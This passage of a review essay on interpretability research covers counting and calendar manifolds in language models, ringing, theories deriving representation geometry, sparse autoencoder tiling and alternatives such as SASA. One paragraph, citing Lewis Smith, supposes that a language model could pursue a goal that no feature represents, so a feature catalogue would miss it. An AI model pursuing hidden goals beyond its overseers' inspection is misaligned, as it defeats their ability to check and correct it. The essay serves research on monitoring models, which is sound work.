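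T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, using text wrapped at 150 characters. Most of the newer models predicted line breaks well, with Gemma 2 right 71% to 78% of the time. GPT-2 models reached at most 20%, even though the largest is bigger than a Pythia model that reached 64%. In the stronger models, the counts again formed a smooth, ordered curve, and each SAE latent again covered a stretch of it. But the layers where the count was easiest to read came later than in Haiku, and three dimensions usually held over 90% of the variance. T-Tech reported no interventions, analysis of attention heads or test for ringing, so the mechanism remains untested in open models.

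### Ringing and interference

In Haiku, the vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for more distant counts have negative similarity, and those for counts even further apart are slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, after the ripples that appear when a signal loses its high frequencies.

A simplified version shows where it comes from. Take 150 vectors arranged in a circle, each similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to all the rest. This pattern needs many dimensions. The best approximation in five keeps only the slowest waves in it, and if each vector had few similar neighbours, the similarity between two vectors at angle θ around the circle becomes roughly

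(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This is 1 at θ = 0, falls to −0.25 at about 104 degrees and climbs back to 0.2 on the opposite side. The team also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracting its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelling the others, and the same ripples appeared.

Gurnee and colleagues equate ringing with interference. The unwanted similarities would vanish with unlimited dimensions, and squeezing the vectors into few dimensions creates them, so superposition can explain the ripples. It doesn't explain the order of the counts, because both models assume that order. The circle of 150 vectors has the desired similarities built in, and in the simulation the researchers chose which points attract. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues had no such attraction. It is plausible here because the model's count is off by about five characters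 on average and neighbouring counts call for nearly the same behaviour, but that reason comes from the task rather than from a shortage of dimensions.

### Deriving the geometry from data

Modell and colleagues make the assumption about similarity explicit. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as dates around a year, and assume that each value has its own direction and that the directions vary continuously. They also assume that, for nearby values, cosine similarity is a decreasing function g of squared distance. For two unit vectors u and v whose values lie a small distance d apart,

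‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²

so lengths along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept. In embeddings from an OpenAI model, this fitted dates well (a correlation of 0.97) and colours weakly. Years in GPT-2 were in almost perfect order, but the spacing was wrong until the researchers switched to a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, when GPT-2 came out. The correlation was then 0.99. Since they chose that scale after the simpler one failed, it needs a test on other models. The theory adds to superposition by giving distances a meaning, but it assumes the link between similarity and distance that Mendel wanted explained.

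Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive that link for word embeddings. The dot products of these vectors approximate a table of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. If the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place. The natural components of such a table are sine and cosine waves, so month t has coordinates

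(a₁ cos(2πt/12), a₁ sin(2πt/12), a₂ cos(4πt/12), a₂ sin(4πt/12), …)

When co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance in time, a₁ is the largest amplitude. The first two coordinates then form a circle in calendar order, and the other coordinates add smaller oscillations. For years, which don't wrap around, the same reasoning gives an open curve.

The proof assumes evenly spaced words and enough dimensions to hold the whole table, but the circle can appear without these conditions. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences between months from Wikipedia statistics, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings of 25,000 words still put the months in order, because words like "ski" are also associated with the season. Language models show similar shapes, but the proof doesn't cover them. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries,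 including those that relate major and minor chords, where it yields the circle of fifths. Both results fit Mendel's second possibility, a general theory that supplements superposition, but they don't explain why SAEs work, which Mendel required of a replacement.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) stays closest to superposition. They trained the autoencoder from the original toy models on real text, with 10,000 common words as the features. A word counted as active if it appeared anywhere in a block of text. Because related words appear together, interference between them can help. For example, "December" raises the network's estimate of "Christmas", and that adjustment is usually right. The months formed an ordered circle, and related words formed clusters.

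This happened mainly when dimensions were scarce or when training penalised large weights. In a smaller test with twelve features correlated in a cycle, the network formed a circle with fewer than six dimensions, opposite pairs with six to ten, and right angles with twelve. So superposition can produce the order when the correlations are realistic. This set-up still differs from the weekday latents, because January and February can both appear in a block of text, but a single token names only one month.

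The two theories also make different predictions about large models. In the autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues, the circle disappears once every feature has room for its own direction. In word embeddings it remains, because the training target there is the co-occurrence table itself. Testing whether calendar circles fade as language models get wider would help decide between the theories.

Correlations can't explain every shape. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, with no pair appearing more than once. Its embeddings still contained a map of the United States, so the geometry came from the task. With only the map's dimensions kept, the network was 93% accurate, compared with 98% for the full network. Brill (2024) makes a similar exception for modular arithmetic in *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, which presents a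 more speculative theory. The theory models data as randomly filled sites on a grid and treats features as coordinates on the resulting clusters. It loosely accounts for feature splitting and comes closest to Mendel's third possibility, a new general theory, but it keeps superposition as the way models store sparse features.

Haiku's counting curve probably belongs with the map of cities. Character counts aren't words, so they have no co-occurrence table, and the model has to compute them before it can place them in order.

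## What does the geometry mean for plans built on sparse autoencoders?

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each latent fired on a shorter arc. Adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until the SAE had dozens.

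The sparsity penalty explains this. Four latents pointing right, up, left and down can already rebuild every point on the circle. But a point halfway between two of them needs both at strength 0.71, for a total of 1.41, while a latent pointing straight at it would need a strength of only 1. With N evenly spaced latents, the smallest total activity that rebuilds the circle exactly averages

tan(π/N) / (π/N)

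This is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. The extra latents lower the penalty, by less each time, but don't let the SAE express anything new.

### Does tiling crowd out rarer features?

Some safety plans depend on finding all of a model's features, and a latent that covers one more arc of a common circle can't represent a rare feature. Michaud and colleagues treat training as the division of a budget, an idea they adapt from Brill's work on neural networks. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy subspaces at right angles. If feature i appears in a share pᵢ of activations and receives nᵢ latents, the SAE minimises

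Σᵢ pᵢ L(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N

where L(n) is the loss on a feature that has n latents. A feature that is simply on or off needs one latent, so an SAE with N latents finds the N most common features of this kind. For manifolds, the model assumes that frequency falls with rank as i^−(1+α) and that the loss on each falls as n^−β. The best division then gives feature i a number of latents proportional to i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β).

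If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 0.73, so an SAE with ten times the latents finds about 5.4 times the features. In a very large SAE, the most common feature alone would take about 30% of the latents. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case where only the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were on or off. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the manifold.

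The same paper gives a good reason to doubt that this happens in practice. The worrying results came from hollow spheres, where every point is equally far from the centre. In six to eight dimensions, these spheres had a β of about 0.05 and could absorb 10,000 latents. When the distance from the centre varied, the gains stopped at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Real features, including the weekdays in GPT-2, do vary in strength.

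The encoder probably prevents the tiling. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proved in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that adding a direction between the axes of a sphere lowers the penalised loss if each input gets the best possible strengths. The loss should fall in the same way at any distance from the centre, but a real encoder can't compute the best strengths for each input. It compares a dot product with a fixed offset, and a weak input along a latent's direction can have the same dot product as a stronger input at an angle to it, so the latent can't respond only to a short arc.

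Michaud and colleagues could not establish which regime real SAEs are in. Heavy tiling should leave many decoder vectors almost parallel to their nearest neighbours, but few were in Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of SAEs. In one of these SAEs, with 262,000 latents, the near-duplicates were all paired with latents that never fired. Firing frequencies were less informative. They decreased with rank, with an exponent between 0.57 and 0.74, which Michaud and colleagues interpret as an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their model is 1 + α, which would make α negative.

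### How SAEs divide up a manifold

An SAE can reconstruct a manifold well and still organise it badly. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this with a model of activations that they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σᵢ∈S fᵢ(mᵢ)

S is the small set of concepts present in the input, mᵢ is a point on concept i's manifold, and fᵢ places that point in activation space. If every manifold is a ray, this is the linear representation hypothesis. An SAE can represent such a manifold in several ways:

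| Regime | How the latents cover the manifold | How they fire |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | A small fixed group spans the manifold's subspace | Together, at every point |
| Shattering | Each latent covers its own stretch | Rarely together |
| Dilution | Many latents overlap, and no small group is enough | Some together, some not |

All three appeared in a synthetic test. The team took 48 known shapes, including spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and added them together four at a time in 128 dimensions. As the team let more latents fire at once, the SAEs went from shattering to capture to dilution.

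The team then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents each. They collected activations for concepts such as colours, temperatures, ages, weekdays and years, and rebuilt each manifold from only the few latents that explained it best. As they added latents, the reconstructions kept improving well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. Current SAEs are therefore in the dilution regime, at least in this layer. On the manifold of years, most SAEs had some latents that fired every tenth year, tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade.

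The comparison between SAEs is the most useful result for Mendel's argument. Individual latents matched poorly from one SAE to another, but their combined activity on a given manifold agreed closely. The shape that the latents jointly describe therefore depends much less on the choice of SAE than the list of latents does.

### Where is the meaning?

A researcher who wants to see the whole shape has to know which latents belong to it. Where Engels and colleagues had compared decoder vectors, Bhalla and colleagues looked at firing. They recorded each latent as on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

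p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall, and Jᵢⱼ is the direct link between latents i and j after controlling for all the others. A strong negative link is as informative as a positive one, because latents that cover different stretches of the same curve exclude each other.

Bhalla and colleagues compared measures using the three best latents for each of three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature). Ising links and conditional co-activation (how often one latent fires when another does) both separated the three groups cleanly, but cosine similarity between decoder vectors did not separate them. They conclude that latents belong to the same manifold because they fire together, and that their directions are a poor guide to which manifold they belong to.

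If that is right, the positions of decoder vectors are less meaningful than Mendel's post suggests. But nine latents from one layer of one model are a small sample, and Engels and colleagues had the opposite result: they found the calendar circles by cosine similarity but not by firing. This may be partly because they used Jaccard similarity, the overlap in when two latents fire, which is close to zero both for unrelated latents and for latents that exclude each other. The Ising model can distinguish these cases. But the choice of measure can't be the full explanation, because conditional co-activation can't distinguish them either and still worked in Llama.

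Once the groups of features were known, Bhalla and colleagues got their most faithful pictures of the weekdays and colours by projecting activations onto the subspace spanned by a group's decoder vectors. The method doesn't require each vector's position to be meaningful, because many different sets of vectors span the same subspace. This fits Bloom's comment on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that the order of the weekdays is present in GPT-2's decoder vectors but much clearer in the rebuilt activations.

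Mendel's claim is therefore better supported if it is about activations. The order of the days of the week lies in the arrangement of the model's activations, and decoder vectors reflect it indirectly. The point about lists still holds, because a list of labelled latents also leaves out how their firing is related.

### Is there a complete list to find?

Mendel argued that even a perfect list of features would not be enough. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that there may be no such list. Smith accepts that models represent many things as directions, but doubts that they represent everything this way, with a simple meaning for each direction. A plan to make a model safe by checking all its features works only if they do.

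Smith's main example is the chess program AlphaZero. It may choose a move because a search through a great many positions favoured it, in which case the reason for the choice isn't represented anywhere in the program. Similarly, animals behave much as if they were trying to maximise the number of their descendants, without representing that goal. A language model might pursue a goal in the same way, and a catalogue of its features would not include it. Smith also counts the weekday circles as evidence against the strong claim, though they only refute the version in which every feature is one-dimensional. In a later review, Smith thought the original post had been too cautious in not calling the hypothesis wrong.

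### Features of the data or of the model?

In January 2025, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, at Apollo, expanded on Mendel's warning that activations contain structure the model never uses. Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve, but its computation treats them as unrelated. The activations still trace the curve, so an SAE will learn features that each cover part of it, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model uses the curve.

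In a second example, the model creates structure as a by-product. Ten neurons can approximate x² if the next layer adds up their outputs with the right weights. Only one direction in their ten-dimensional space then matters, and the other nine are left over from the calculation. Finding the important direction requires looking at the next layer's weights, because nothing in the activations marks it.

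Chughtai and Bushnaq concluded that a good decomposition has to use information about the model's computation. They discussed training on several layers at once, as crosscoders do, but conceded that standard crosscoders have similar problems. A more radical option is to split the model's *weights*, rather than its activations, into simple parts that each do a distinct job, which Apollo was then attempting. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq also questions an assumption behind SAEs, arguing that a model's features need not form a dictionary for its activations.

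One of several good replies to the post was that researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing it and watching the output. This is a strong answer for the weekday circle, which passed such tests in Llama and Mistral. Bhalla and colleagues added more examples. When they moved Llama's activations along the temperature curve, its words changed smoothly from cold to hot. But the test can't easily distinguish the model's own feature from another direction close to it. And when an SAE cuts a curve into arcs, the test doesn't show that the model uses those arcs as units.

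Another commenter didn't mind if an SAE finds "red square" where the model has "red" and "square", as long as people learn which concepts are present. A reply defending the post said that the raw neurons already contain all the same information, so the entire task is to find the right units. A third reply defended studying activations rather than weights, arguing that people can't tell from its weights whether a network that sorts A from B is safe unless they know what A and B are.

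SAEs trained on networks with random weights raise the same issue, since their latents score about as well on automated interpretability tests as latents from trained networks. A reply in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* attributes this to latents that fire on a single token, which are the easiest to describe. It adds that SAEs on trained models also find latents for a token's position, while SAEs on random networks don't. This suggests that the scores are a poor test of whether latents reflect what the model has learned, and that at least some latents do.

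### Regrouping latents or replacing them

Bhalla and colleagues are more optimistic about SAEs than Apollo was, because an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, and researchers can reassemble it if it is fragmented. Their method recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias in Llama without being given them in advance, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They think fragmentation also explains some known failings of SAEs. Two SAEs may learn different latents because there are many ways to cover a curve with latents, and steering with a single latent may work badly because it pushes the activation off the curve.

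Still, they call regrouping a workaround, because latents that serve several purposes blur the firing statistics. Fragments also carry the "complexity tax" that Anthropic's team described in its study of line breaks. According to the passage quoted in *The future of interpretability is geometric*, a geometric description can reduce the tax only where someone has found a way to parameterise the manifold.

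The alternative is to train a dictionary of subspaces. Dalili and Mahdavi's design, SASA, replaces single latents with groups of six directions. For each activation, it keeps the 20 groups that respond most strongly. Within those groups, the six strengths can take any values without a sparsity penalty, so splitting a circle gives the SAE no advantage. A separate penalty favors groups that use fewer dimensions.

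Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three kinds of ordinary SAE on GPT-2, giving each 24,576 decoder vectors. In the table below, absorption means that the main latents for a property are weakly active or inactive while other latents represent it.

| Measure on GPT-2 | Best ordinary SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance kept when reconstructions replace activations | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters of words | 21.4% | 8.7% |
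| Mean absorption, families such as weekdays and countries | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in telling which member of a family is present | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of automated descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

In Mistral 7B, 77 latents of an ordinary SAE responded to month names, whereas a single SASA group represented all twelve months in a ring, in calendar order. In prompts that called for a month, removing that group's subspace cut the probability of the model naming one from 86% to 41%, while removing other groups hardly changed it.

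One problem with SASA is that a single group can mix several concepts. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its subspace. Such mixtures are hard to describe in a phrase, which may be why the descriptions score lower. Mendel's complaint also applies to a list of groups, because the label "months" doesn't show that the group contains a ring or how it relates to its neighbours.

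Goodfire has developed a similar design, the block-sparse featurizer, mainly for vision models, and presents it as a simple alternative to SAEs. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) derives the design from the assumption that activations are sparse sums of points on manifolds. According to *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), the featurizer can switch on a whole colour circle as one unit, which should reduce tiling. By November, *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) had extended the method by using the objects in images to guide training.

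### Why SAEs lost favour, and how people use them now

Much of the disappointment with SAEs has little to do with geometry. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks in 2025. Bhalla and colleagues cite other studies in which simple methods steered models better than SAEs did, or in which SAEs added little to probing, the detection of a property from a model's activations. Curved features may account for part of this poor performance, but probably not most of it. SAEs are usually compared with linear probes in such tests, and a linear probe also uses a single direction, so its advantage can't come from handling curves better. Better scores wouldn't rebut Mendel's argument either, because he assumes that the latents are already perfect.

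SAEs are still widely used, but with more modest aims. Scherlis, reviewing Mendel's post, thought they were still popular but had lost some followers over the previous year. Smith now sees them as an approximate tool for exploring and debugging models, no longer as a way to find a model's true variables. Bhalla and colleagues cite the use of SAEs to debug deployed systems and to find possible markers of Alzheimer's disease in a model trained on epigenetic data. In May 2026 Goodfire was working on replacements, but still called methods of this kind useful for decomposing activations if researchers keep their limits in mind.

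An incomplete and fragmented list of features is often good enough for exploration. A researcher who finds a latent for deception has learned something about the model, even if the dictionary misses a lot. But a plan to check every feature for danger needs a complete list, and each entry has to make sense on its own. In Llama, at least, a single latent often covers only part of a curve.
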